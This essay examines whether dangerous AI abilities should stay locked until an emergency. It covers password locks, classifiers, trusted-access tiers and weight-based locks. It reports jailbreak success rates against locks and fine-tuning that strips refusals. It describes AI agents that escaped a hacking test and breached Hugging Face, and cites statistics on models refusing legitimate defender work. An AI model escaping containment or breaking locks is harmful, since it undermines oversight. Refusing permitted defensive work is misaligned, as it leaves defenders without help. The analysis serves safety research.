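# Emergency-Only AI Capabilities: Should Dangerous Abilities Be Kept Locked Until a Crisis?

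## What is a latent emergency capability?

A latent emergency capability is a dangerous ability that an AI system has but does not show in normal use, and that the people who control the system intend to unlock only after someone has declared an emergency. Candidates include finding exploitable flaws in software and designing pathogens, which defenders might want to do in a crisis but which could do great harm at other times. Under the proposal, a developer would build the ability in (or leave it in), lock it, and give some person or body the means to unlock it.

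An AI model can often do more than its responses show. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt would get it to do so, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt for translating single French words into English could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but could not include a French–English dictionary. A capability the model possesses is hidden from a developer or auditor who does not know a prompt that elicits it. This makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since there may always be a better prompt that nobody has tried.

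Their definition covers only prompting and, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, leaves out abilities that a little further training would bring out. This gap is serious for dangerous abilities because anyone who has a model's files can train it further. A more useful definition of a capability is anything a model can do when someone prompts or trains it with reasonable effort, whether or not it normally does it. Elicitation is prompting or training a model to bring out the most it can do. A latent capability is one that a system has but does not show in normal use. An emergency capability is a latent, high-risk capability that its keepers reserve for use after an emergency is declared. "Reasonable effort" has no precise threshold, and might mean an afternoon of prompting for a hobbyist or several months of training for an intelligence service.

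The switch is whatever makes a latent capability usable. It might be a setting on the provider's servers, a secret key, an added module, or a separate model kept in storage. A switch-holder is any person or body able to operate the switch, with or without permission, such as an engineer with administrator rights or a thief with the key. A wrongful unlock occurs when someone unlocks the capability outside a real emergency, whether through theft, abuse, error or habit. Habit counts because staff who open a lock every week for convenience defeat its purpose, even if they mean no harm.

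### Weights, safeguards and access

A current AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, software adjusts the weights repeatedly during training, based on examples, so nobody has to write them by hand. Most of the computing goes into pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data to adapt the model to a task or make it more useful in general. It is usually far cheaper than pre-training, and it can make a model safer or more dangerous. For example, a criminal with a copy of the weights can fine-tune a model to answer requests for weapon designs that a company had fine-tuned it to refuse.

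Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that a provider uses to restrict what a model gives its users. Refusal training is fine-tuning of the kind just described. A filter is separate software that checks the model's inputs or outputs.

How well any of this works depends on whether the developer has published the model's weights. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can monitor traffic, tighten safeguards or cut off a customer. An open-weight model has published weights, so anyone can run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users of such a model can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

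This difference is close to decisive for an emergency capability. In principle, only a limited number of people can unlock a hosted model. Once the weights are public, anyone with a copy and enough skill can try to break the lock without interference for as long as they like. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore calls for judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, while a proprietary model can be judged as its provider intends to run it, with safeguards. A thief who copies a hosted model's weights has, in effect, an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but it cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

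### Four states of a dangerous ability

In any given model, a dangerous ability is in one of four states:

- It is freely available: a user asks for it and the model supplies it. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, has no safeguards that block cybersecurity requests, though refusal training presumably still makes it turn down some of them.
- It is present but blocked. The weights can produce it, and refusal training or a filter stands in the way.
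- It is present but locked, either within the weights, so that it appears only in response to a secret key, or in a part that the developer can detach and store elsewhere.
- It is absent, and no reasonable amount of prompting or further training brings it out.

A chatbot that refuses a request often still has the ability to fulfil it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describe evidence that safety fine-tuning often acts as a suppressive "wrapper" over abilities that remain in place. Later fine-tuning on an unrelated task can accidentally bring the suppressed behaviour back, especially with poorly chosen training settings. Filters don't change the model's weights at all. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, similarly describes safety training as teaching the model to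 use an ability selectively, depending on how legitimate a request appears. Wybitul adds that many "unlearning" methods, which aim to delete specific knowledge from a finished model, mask the knowledge and leave it recoverable.

Many deployed models therefore already have dangerous latent capabilities that their provider can unlock by turning off a filter or fine-tuning the model. These methods are crude, and for such models the proposal would add only a stronger lock and a rule that permits unlocking in emergencies alone.

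Blocked and locked abilities differ in what opens them. Refusal training and filters respond to the content of a request and the story around it, so a well-disguised request may get through. A lock opens with a key or the return of a missing part, so the wording of the request should make no difference. Researchers have built both kinds of lock. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) presents a method that steers hazardous knowledge into separable "expert" components and removes them before delivery.

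Absence is the hardest of the four states to define, and it is probably best measured by how much effort it would take to give the model the ability. Developers pursue it mainly by filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data, so that the model never learns it. Barez and colleagues report an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered material on biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat text. That is strong resistance, though these models are small by current standards.

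In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made unwanted knowledge even harder to restore by filtering the data and interleaving ordinary pre-training with steps that pushed the model away from that knowledge. They tested this on medical knowledge, measuring how well a model predicted unseen text from PubMed, a database of medical research. At one billion weights, their model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model trained only on filtered data before it predicted PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model. An attacker with enough text and computing power could still restore the knowledge. A model with access to a search tool may also be able to look up what it lacks, without any change to its weights.

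### Fable and Mythos

The clearest current example of one model in two states is a pair that Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios described the Mythos deployment as a collaboration with the US government (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic called the two the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. The law firm HSF Kramer described the same relationship in reverse, calling Fable "essentially Mythos with certain safety guardrails built in for public use".

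The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When one flags a request to Fable about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model trigger the same handover. More than 95% of sessions involve no handover, and in those sessions, Anthropic says, Fable performs effectively as well as Mythos. In the company's offensive hacking tests, which included no attempts to bypass the safeguards, Fable made no progress when the classifiers were set to block requests outright. An outsider who could examine only Fable, and only with straightforward requests, could easily conclude that the model cannot hack.

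The safeguards can also be removed by subject. The first Mythos 5 users received the model without its cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned a separate programme that would give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards in place. The same set of weights can thus be offered to different groups with different safeguards removed. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, Fable and Mythos are still one underlying model, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

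Fable's hacking ability is a latent capability by the definition above. The switch consists of classifier settings and user permissions on a hosted service, and Anthropic is the main switch-holder. It is not an emergency capability, because Mythos customers can use it without anyone declaring an emergency. Those customers have trusted access, meaning standing permission for vetted users. Break-glass access, which lets a user bypass normal permissions in an emergency, with logging and later review, would be closer to the proposal. Fable and Mythos are good evidence that a provider can keep a dangerous ability in a mass-market product and make it available only to a few chosen users, but they provide no evidence about whether anyone can confine such an ability to emergencies.

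One route to a wrongful unlock is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many requests. More than 1,000 hours of testing in an external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one within a brief initial testing period. Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that they can be caught before anyone uses them at scale.

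### An unlock switch and a kill switch

In discussions of AI, an "emergency switch" often means a kill switch, which turns a system off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes halting a system in its definition of control and lists shutdown among the steps a deployer can take after spotting a risk. Anthropic used this kind of switch in June 2026, when it disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a US government directive.

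An unlock switch works in the opposite direction from a kill switch, and using it by mistake is harder to undo. Someone who presses a kill switch by mistake interrupts a service, which can be expensive, or worse if a hospital relies on it, but the operator can usually turn the system back on. Someone who unlocks a dangerous capability by mistake can lock it again but can't take back what it produced in the meantime, such as a list of unpatched flaws in widely used software. A kill switch should therefore be easy to reach, while an unlock switch should be hard to reach in ordinary times and quick to operate in an emergency, two requirements that conflict. Any unlocking scheme also needs an off switch to end access when the emergency is over. Neither switch is much use on an open-weight model, because the developer doesn't control the copies.

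### Leaving out, locking and building

A developer who takes both the danger and the possible emergency seriously has three broad options. The first is to leave the capability out and accept that it will be missing in a crisis. This takes deliberate work, because models develop abilities that nobody planned. Anthropic did not explicitly train its models to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill that is useful in gene therapy but worrying elsewhere, yet its Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering harmful examples out of the training data is ten times as effective as adding defences after training, but warns that it may also damage beneficial abilities.

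The developer can instead lock the capability. It then exists from the day training ends and could be ready within minutes of an emergency declaration, but it could also be stolen or misused at any time, even when there is no emergency.

Alternatively, the developer can keep suitable data, staff and computers ready, and fine-tune a model to add the capability only after an emergency is declared. Until then there are no dangerous weights to steal, although the data and the training recipe would need guarding. This approach causes a delay, which may grow as methods for keeping abilities out of models improve, because whatever slows an attacker's retraining also slows the developer's. The developer could avoid the delay by keeping a second, unfiltered model in secure storage, but that model would already have the capability, so the developer would be locking up an existing capability instead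 of building one when needed.

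## Why would anyone want a capability that opens only in an emergency?

The case for an emergency unlock starts from the fact that attackers and defenders can use the same abilities. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software is useful to the hospital's security staff and to a gang that wants to extort the hospital. On an ordinary day, a provider may reasonably decide that opening this ability to everyone would do more harm than good, since few defenders need it urgently and some attackers would use it at once. During an attack, the victim needs the ability much more, while the risk of opening it to that one victim for a few days stays fairly small. Unlocking it only at such times would recover much of the benefit and give up little protection.

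The case for an emergency-only capability holds only if safeguards stop legitimate users in a crisis, if what they block matters to the outcome, and if there is no simpler way to get it to those users in time. In one well-documented case, safeguards hindered a defender during a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

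Over a weekend in July, a swarm of AI agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's computers, collected passwords and access tokens, and moved through several internal clusters. OpenAI later identified the agents as its own models, which had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability. At the time, Hugging Face knew only that the attacker was automated and very fast.

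According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading models from commercial providers. The requests included large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the servers that controlled the attack, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Fortune (2026). The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face says that using AI let it finish the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

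In light of this, Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and checking a capable model that they can run themselves. It added that "this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the breach, wrote more bluntly for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." An emergency unlock is an exception process, so Lee's remark counts against it.

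Others saw the episode as evidence against the safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that in an active incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". Delangue, whose business depends on open models, went further than his company's disclosure and called proprietary American models dangerous to rely on during an attack.

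Sacks has a point about this task, since blocking it protected nobody. But reading the log of an attack is much less dangerous than writing a new attack, so the fact that providers wrongly blocked log reading is weak evidence that they should allow attack writing. The day after Forlini's article appeared, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacking models had been running with reduced cyber refusals for the test. The incident therefore also illustrates what capable models may do when their safeguards are reduced.

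The episode is weaker support for an emergency unlock than it first appears. Anthropic counts incident response and the reverse engineering of malware as benign, SecurityBrief UK reported, but Fable 5 has a wide "safety margin", so it can block benign requests that its classifiers can't identify as safe. Hugging Face seems to have run into a false alarm on work that Anthropic meant to permit. A more accurate classifier or a reliable way to verify who was asking could have fixed this without unlocking anything dangerous. Using an unlocked hosted model would also have meant sending attack data, and the credentials in it, to an outside company. Hugging Face avoided that by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

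The problem also affects everyday work, where an emergency-only unlock would not help. Many defenders have met high refusal rates across leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Krell, a practitioner at Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because the safeguards on newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis. When Anthropic tightened Fable 5's classifier after a jailbreak, it admitted that the new version flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

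### How models respond to defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, March 2026) measured such refusals on a larger scale. It used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so all the requests were legitimate. The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. Software searched their answers for typical refusal phrases, and the count included deflections and vague, evasive advice as well as outright denials.

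Overall, the models refused 12.2% of requests. The rate was 19.5% for Claude, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama. Requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" met refusal 30.5% of the time, against 11.2% for the rest. The rates also varied greatly by task:

| Task | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- |
| System hardening (tightening a computer's settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
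| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The zero for log analysis seems inconsistent with Hugging Face's experience. One likely reason for the difference is that a student can ask how to search a log without including any attack code, while Hugging Face had to submit the attack itself.

Surprisingly, the models refused requests more often when students said they were authorised, for example by writing that they were on the "blue team" (the defenders) or that the work was for the competition. The models refused 21.8% of these requests, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a statement. When a request contained both a statement of authorisation and an attack-related word, the refusal rate reached 50%.

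Students may have been more likely to mention their authorisation when asking for something alarming, which would produce the same pattern. Campbell and colleagues tested this with rewritten versions of refused requests that left out the authorisation but kept the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In one example, Llama refused a student who wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network for a "cybersecurity competition try-out". It gave a full answer when that phrase was changed to "cybersecurity challenge".

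The rewriting test is suggestive, but if only refused requests went back to the models, the refusal rate could only fall, and some of the drop may be ordinary variation between runs. The published rates also imply that only about one request in twenty stated an authorisation, which leaves just two or three dozen refusals in that group. The refusal detector over-counts as well. In a check on 200 answers, it found refusals in 50%, while human readers found them in 35%. Neither figure fits easily with the overall rate of 12.2% if the 200 were a random sample, as the paper describes them. The study is decent evidence that stating one's authorisation did not help with these models, and weaker evidence that it hurt. Newer models may behave differently.

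It would be hard for any model to do much better from the text alone, because an attacker can type "I am authorised to do this" as easily as a defender can. Suppose one in ten people asking for a certain exploit is an attacker. If attackers and defenders are equally likely to claim authorisation, the claim carries no information, and the chance that someone making it is an attacker remains 10%. If attackers make the claim twice as often, because they hope it will get the model to comply, the chance rises to about 18%. It would then be sensible for the model to be more cautious when someone makes the claim, even though most people making it are honest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned in training to associate such claims with jailbreaks in a similar way.

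The content of a request often doesn't show whether the user is a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from someone fixing the code or from someone planning to break into a system that uses it. Proof of identity has to reach the provider by another route, such as an identity document, a hardware key or a contract. A workable emergency switch also needs evidence from outside the conversation, because a prompt saying that a hospital is under attack is as easy to fake as a claim of authorisation. It needs more evidence than ordinary vetting does, since a correctly identified user can still be wrong, or lying, about the emergency.

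### Outbreaks and restricted biology

Suppose a new virus is spreading and a public health laboratory wants to know which mutations would let the virus escape existing antibodies, so that vaccine designers can prepare for them. The answer would also help someone who wanted to make the virus worse. An AI provider that normally blocks the question might want to answer it for that laboratory during an outbreak.

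Parts of this case rest on evidence. Providers do restrict the subject, as Fable's biology safeguards show. Mythos-class models are skilled at predicting changes to a virus's shell, which suggests the underlying ability is real. Cybersecurity defenders run into refusals, so it is plausible that biologists do too.

The argument for an emergency-only capability assumes that restricted answers would speed up the response to an outbreak by enough to matter, and that the laboratories needing them would not already have access. Both assumptions are doubtful. Laboratory work, clinical trials and manufacturing take up much of the time in a response, and better answers from a model may not shorten them. Moderna settled on the genetic sequence for its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until that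 December. Most of the year went on work other than designing the vaccine, though a restricted model might have helped with other parts of the response.

An outbreak also gives a provider more time than a computer intrusion does. Waiting two days for approval is a serious problem if an attacker is already moving through a network, but much less of one if the response will take months. Governments can easily identify many of the likely users in advance, such as their own public health agencies and the major research laboratories. A wrongful unlock could be far worse, though, because protecting a population takes longer than patching software. Biological capabilities therefore look better suited to early vetting than to a fast emergency switch, although an unexpected outbreak could still make a small, unvetted laboratory important.

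### Trusted access

The main alternative to an emergency unlock is trusted access, which Mythos customers already have. OpenAI began a trusted access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026 and later opened it to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices. Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* contrasted this with Project Glasswing, the tightly controlled consortium through which Anthropic was then releasing Mythos. The two approaches have since become more similar, and both companies now run application programmes with several tiers.

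| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Individuals, companies, governments | None stated |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Security testing, exploit research | Organisations | None stated |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
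| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on one's own or a client's systems, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Testing power grids, flight systems and similar | Organisations, up to 25 users | None; reviewed with the US government |

The tiers differ greatly in what they unlock. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around a model but leaves its refusal training in place. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed a set of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is trained for security work and available only under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI ran this test itself,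 and most incident response is less extreme, but the figures suggest that a Blue user who needed a working exploit during an attack would almost always be refused.

OpenAI restricts access to its newest models more tightly. It applies its standard safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol even for Blue users, and it requires a separate approval on top of Red for GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Cyber comes with extra identity checks and more monitoring. Under either tier, the reduced refusals are off by default in OpenAI's coding app, but an approved user can turn them on with a toggle at any time.

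Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* covers its Mythos models and recent Opus and Sonnet models. The Defense Access tier includes the kind of work that Hugging Face was trying to do. Applicants must prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that their accounts have certain protections. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have some requests blocked by mistake. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so the restrictions on biology remain in every tier.

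Trusted access has two large advantages over an emergency unlock. Its users can practise before they need it, which answers Lee's objection, and nobody has to decide whether an emergency exists. This matters most to defenders who deal with incidents constantly. According to OpenAI, Ukraine's national cyber response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, or about sixteen a day. An emergency-only lock would therefore have been open there all year. OpenAI offered the Ukrainian government Daybreak access in September 2026.

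Vetting also helps with the false alarms. A provider that knows who is asking can more safely loosen a classifier for that user, without relying on the user's own description of the work. If Hugging Face had already been in a suitable programme, its forensic requests might well have gone through.

### Users nobody vetted

Trusted access is least useful to an organisation that has never applied. OpenAI brought Hugging Face, a prominent AI company with its own security team, into its trusted access programme only after the intrusion. A school district or a small hospital is less likely to have thought about applying in advance. To reach more such organisations, OpenAI announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* in September 2026, committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those protecting essential services. The subsidies reduce the cost of access, but an organisation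 still has to apply.

Applying in the middle of an attack is difficult. OpenAI says that an individual who wants Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check, and that completing all the steps does not guarantee approval. Anyone without a suitable key would have to get one during the attack. Lee says the Hugging Face intrusion lasted about four days, so even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access would have taken up half that time. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval.

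A victim can instead hire a security firm that already has access. Anthropic lets approved firms use its models for clients if they have a separate approval for that service, and clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. OpenAI's standard terms limit Daybreak to internal use, but the company has a separate partner programme for firms with outside customers. Hiring a firm could help a good share of unvetted victims without any emergency switch. It works less well for an organisation that can't afford the firm, or when a widespread attack leaves every firm busy.

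Some organisations will fail the vetting however early they apply. In October 2026 Anthropic listed among its reasons for refusing access an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic also takes more care with applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These rules may be sensible, but an organisation that fails them can still be attacked, and an emergency route with the same rules would exclude it again.

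At the start of December 2026, neither company had published a faster route for applicants already under attack, although both programmes' pages listed incident response as an approved use. Ordinary approval has become faster. Anthropic cut its target for Defense Access from seven business days in October to two days by December. The technology vendor WWT reports in *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* that some applicants hear back within one business day, and it advises companies to get verified before an incident.

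Providers can evidently move quickly when they want to. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models on July 20 and said on July 21 that Hugging Face was already in the trusted access programme. This case was unusual because OpenAI had caused the emergency, so it knew the emergency was real. A stranger's claim to be under attack would be much harder to check, and an attacker could make the same claim.

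For most cyber defence, then, speeding up ordinary vetting would probably achieve more than a special lock. The case for an emergency unlock is stronger when a capability is too dangerous for even vetted users to hold every day. Somebody could steal or misuse any account with standing access. Giving 75 people access all year creates 27,375 person-days of access, while giving five people access for four days creates 20. The risk wouldn't fall in exact proportion, because an attacker might strike during those four days or steal the key beforehand, but the difference is large. The advantage disappears if emergencies are frequent, or if the people who get access can't use an unfamiliar tool well enough to help.

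## How can a capability be locked inside a model and unlocked later?

If a capability is too dangerous for vetted users to have every day, its lock must withstand determined attempts to break it. The available methods differ mainly in how much of the capability stays in the system while it is locked. This matters because an attacker who obtained the system could exploit whatever remains. The table lists the methods from the weakest separation to the strongest.

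| Method | The switch | What remains while the capability is locked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards lifted for chosen accounts | A setting on the provider's servers | The whole capability, behind filters |
| Secret key in the prompt | A string of text | The whole capability, in a model trained to hide it |
| Refusal adapter | A small add-on that the provider detaches | The whole capability, underneath the add-on |
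| Adjustable privilege levels | A list of numbers saying how much of each layer to run | All the weights, some of them idle |
| Rearranged weights | A list of weights that trade places | All the weights, in the wrong order |
| Removable module | A setting, or a separate file of weights | Traces in the rest of the model, if the module is stored elsewhere |
| Separately trained models | A second complete model | Whatever the first model picked up from filtered data |

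The order is approximate. For example, a refusal adapter resists clever prompts much better than a password does, but neither would slow down someone who had stolen the weights. AI companies already use account settings, and OpenAI also runs separately trained cyber models. The evidence for the other methods comes from research models, most with fewer than ten billion weights.

### Account settings and passwords

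The settings that separate Fable from Mythos don't change the model itself, so the strength of the lock depends entirely on the classifiers, the login system and the people who run them. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days so that its staff can look for attacks spread over many requests.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates three levels of access with a published flaw in React, a popular web framework. GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards refused to write a working exploit. With trusted access, the same model wrote one but declined to try it on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with extra training, ran the exploit and broke into the test server.

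OpenAI said it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend to increase its ability significantly. If so, the general model already had most of the ability, and the extra training removed refusals. Keeping separate weights for the two models does little to lock away a dangerous skill if the general model already has it.

The password locks that Greenblatt and colleagues trained into their models are also weak. Anyone who has seen the password can copy it, and a little fine-tuning opened the locks without the password.

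*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) tested whether prompts alone could do the same, using models trained to refuse questions on a chosen subject unless the password was present. An automated attack that invents and refines jailbreaks got past the lock in 68% to 97% of attempts, depending on the model and the subject. The locks also interfered with one another. When one model had locks on both mathematics and database queries, the mathematics lock almost stopped working, and the model still scored 35% on mathematics, compared with 40% before any locking.

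### Refusal adapters

He and colleagues built Locket to avoid these problems. It uses adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour when added to its original weights. Developers usually use adapters to give a model new skills, but Locket's adapters lock a capability by making the model refuse questions on a subject. The provider's server checks which capabilities a customer may use and attaches adapters to lock the rest. Detaching an adapter unlocks the capability.

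To train an adapter, He and colleagues paired each question on the locked subject with a fixed refusal and a useful answer, and trained the model to prefer the refusal. They made the refusal harder to bypass with latent adversarial training, which searches for the small change to the model's internal signals that would push it hardest towards answering, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. The training also penalises changes in the model's responses to ordinary questions.

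Attaching several adapters at once initially made the model answer every prompt with "Sorry, sorry", because the adapters reinforced one another. The researchers fixed this by capping the combined adapter's strength in each layer at or below that of the strongest single adapter.

Accuracy on locked subjects fell to zero in every combination in the main tests, which used three models with seven or eight billion weights. The automated attack that had beaten the passwords succeeded in 3% to 5% of attempts. Scores on unlocked subjects fell by at most seven percentage points. That largest drop was in mathematics, from 28% to 21%, so the model lost a quarter of its score on a subject that was supposed to stay available.

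Locket locks a capability by attaching an adapter to the model. Detaching the adapter took 0.02 seconds, so in an emergency the time spent deciding would matter far more than the time spent unlocking. But if the server fails to attach an adapter, the customer gets the full model, whereas a lock on a dangerous capability should stay shut when something breaks. A thief who copied the base model could also leave the adapters off. Locket was designed for selling premium features on a hosted service, and its threat model excludes attackers who have the weights.

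### Running less of the model

A provider can also restrict a model by switching off part of its computation. Much of the work in each layer consists of multiplying the input by large tables of weights. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, replaced selected tables with a sum of simpler components in a fixed order:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b<sub>g</sub>a<sub>g</sub>

Here each b is a column of numbers, each a is a row, and g is the privilege level. At the highest level, the software uses all the table's components. At a lower level, it leaves out the later ones. Each training step trained both the full model and a randomly chosen lower level, so that the model would remain usable with components removed.

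Lowering g everywhere makes a model weaker in general, and it fails at hard problems first. Rauba and colleagues targeted particular subjects by lowering g in only a few places. In a model with half a billion weights, they found settings that reduced scores in chemistry alone, or in chemistry and biology together, with little effect on other subjects. The switch is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable table. The omitted components stay in the model's files, and the researchers warn that adaptive prompting or fine-tuning may recover what the settings suppress.

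In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) used the same mechanism to give different users different settings. Their main model, with 1.7 billion weights, had 84 adjustable tables with ten levels each. They searched for settings that lowered its scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity while preserving its performance on related college subjects and its general fluency. They used half of the questions for the search and kept the other half for a single final measurement.

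The effects on the fresh questions were small. The chosen biology settings cut accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, from about 40 points above guessing. That left about nine-tenths of the measured biology knowledge in use, so the lock would not protect anyone. The chemistry settings cut accuracy by 5.3 points, from about 23 points above guessing. Cybersecurity accuracy rose by one point, and every cybersecurity setting exceeded the limit on lost fluency.

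The study, subtitled "Security Composes, Utility Does Not", is more useful for its account of combining restrictions. If one list of settings restricts biology and another restricts chemistry, the software applies both to the same user by taking the lower of the two levels for every table. Vanagas and colleagues use "security composes" to mean that each subject should then stay at least as restricted as it was under its own list.

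They prove this by assuming that running less of the model never raises its score on a restricted subject. This is not strictly true, since lowering a single table raised accuracy in 383 of 2,016 tests, by as much as 4.3 points. But when they combined whole lists and used fresh questions, no restriction weakened by more than 2.4 points, and none weakened by a statistically significant amount. On average, the combinations made the restrictions slightly stronger.

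"Utility does not compose" means that two restrictions can each be harmless to a useful skill and still damage it together. Suppose a model scores the right answer to a history question higher than any wrong answer by a margin of 10, and each restriction reduces that margin by 6. Either restriction alone leaves a margin of 4, so the model still answers correctly and a test shows no damage, but both together leave a margin of −2, and the model answers incorrectly. No one could have predicted this loss from the two separate test scores. In a second model of similar size, no single restriction changed the score on a mix of philosophy, history, law and economics by more than 1.6 points, but all three together cut it by 17.1.

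This matters for an emergency capability because the public would normally use the model with every lock applied at once. They would experience the combined damage from those locks every day, while the benefit would come only in rare emergencies. A developer therefore has to test the model with all the locks applied together.

The result also does not protect against users who cooperate. If one customer has biology unlocked and another has chemistry unlocked, they can exchange answers and have both. Unlocking a capability for one victim of an attack also unlocks it for anyone the victim helps. Vanagas and colleagues assume that users can only send requests, since an attacker who can alter the weights could remove the restrictions.

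### Rearranging the weights

All of these locks fail if the developer publishes the weights. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tries to build one that still works after publication. Its Tiered Language Models have one set of weights that works in two arrangements. In the published arrangement, the model has only its public skills. A secret key lists pairs of components to swap, and after the swaps the model also has its private skills.

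The key moves about 5% of the weights. Each swap exchanges either two attention heads, the units that carry information between words, or two single neurons, always between different layers. Doing this to a finished model would wreck it, so training has to prepare both arrangements from the start. It has two stages:

1. Both arrangements learn from the same general text. The movable weights change only in response to the keyed arrangement's errors, so the public arrangement comes to rely on the other 95%.
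2. The developer freezes that 95% and fine-tunes the movable weights on private data in the keyed arrangement, with a penalty for any change in the public model's output.

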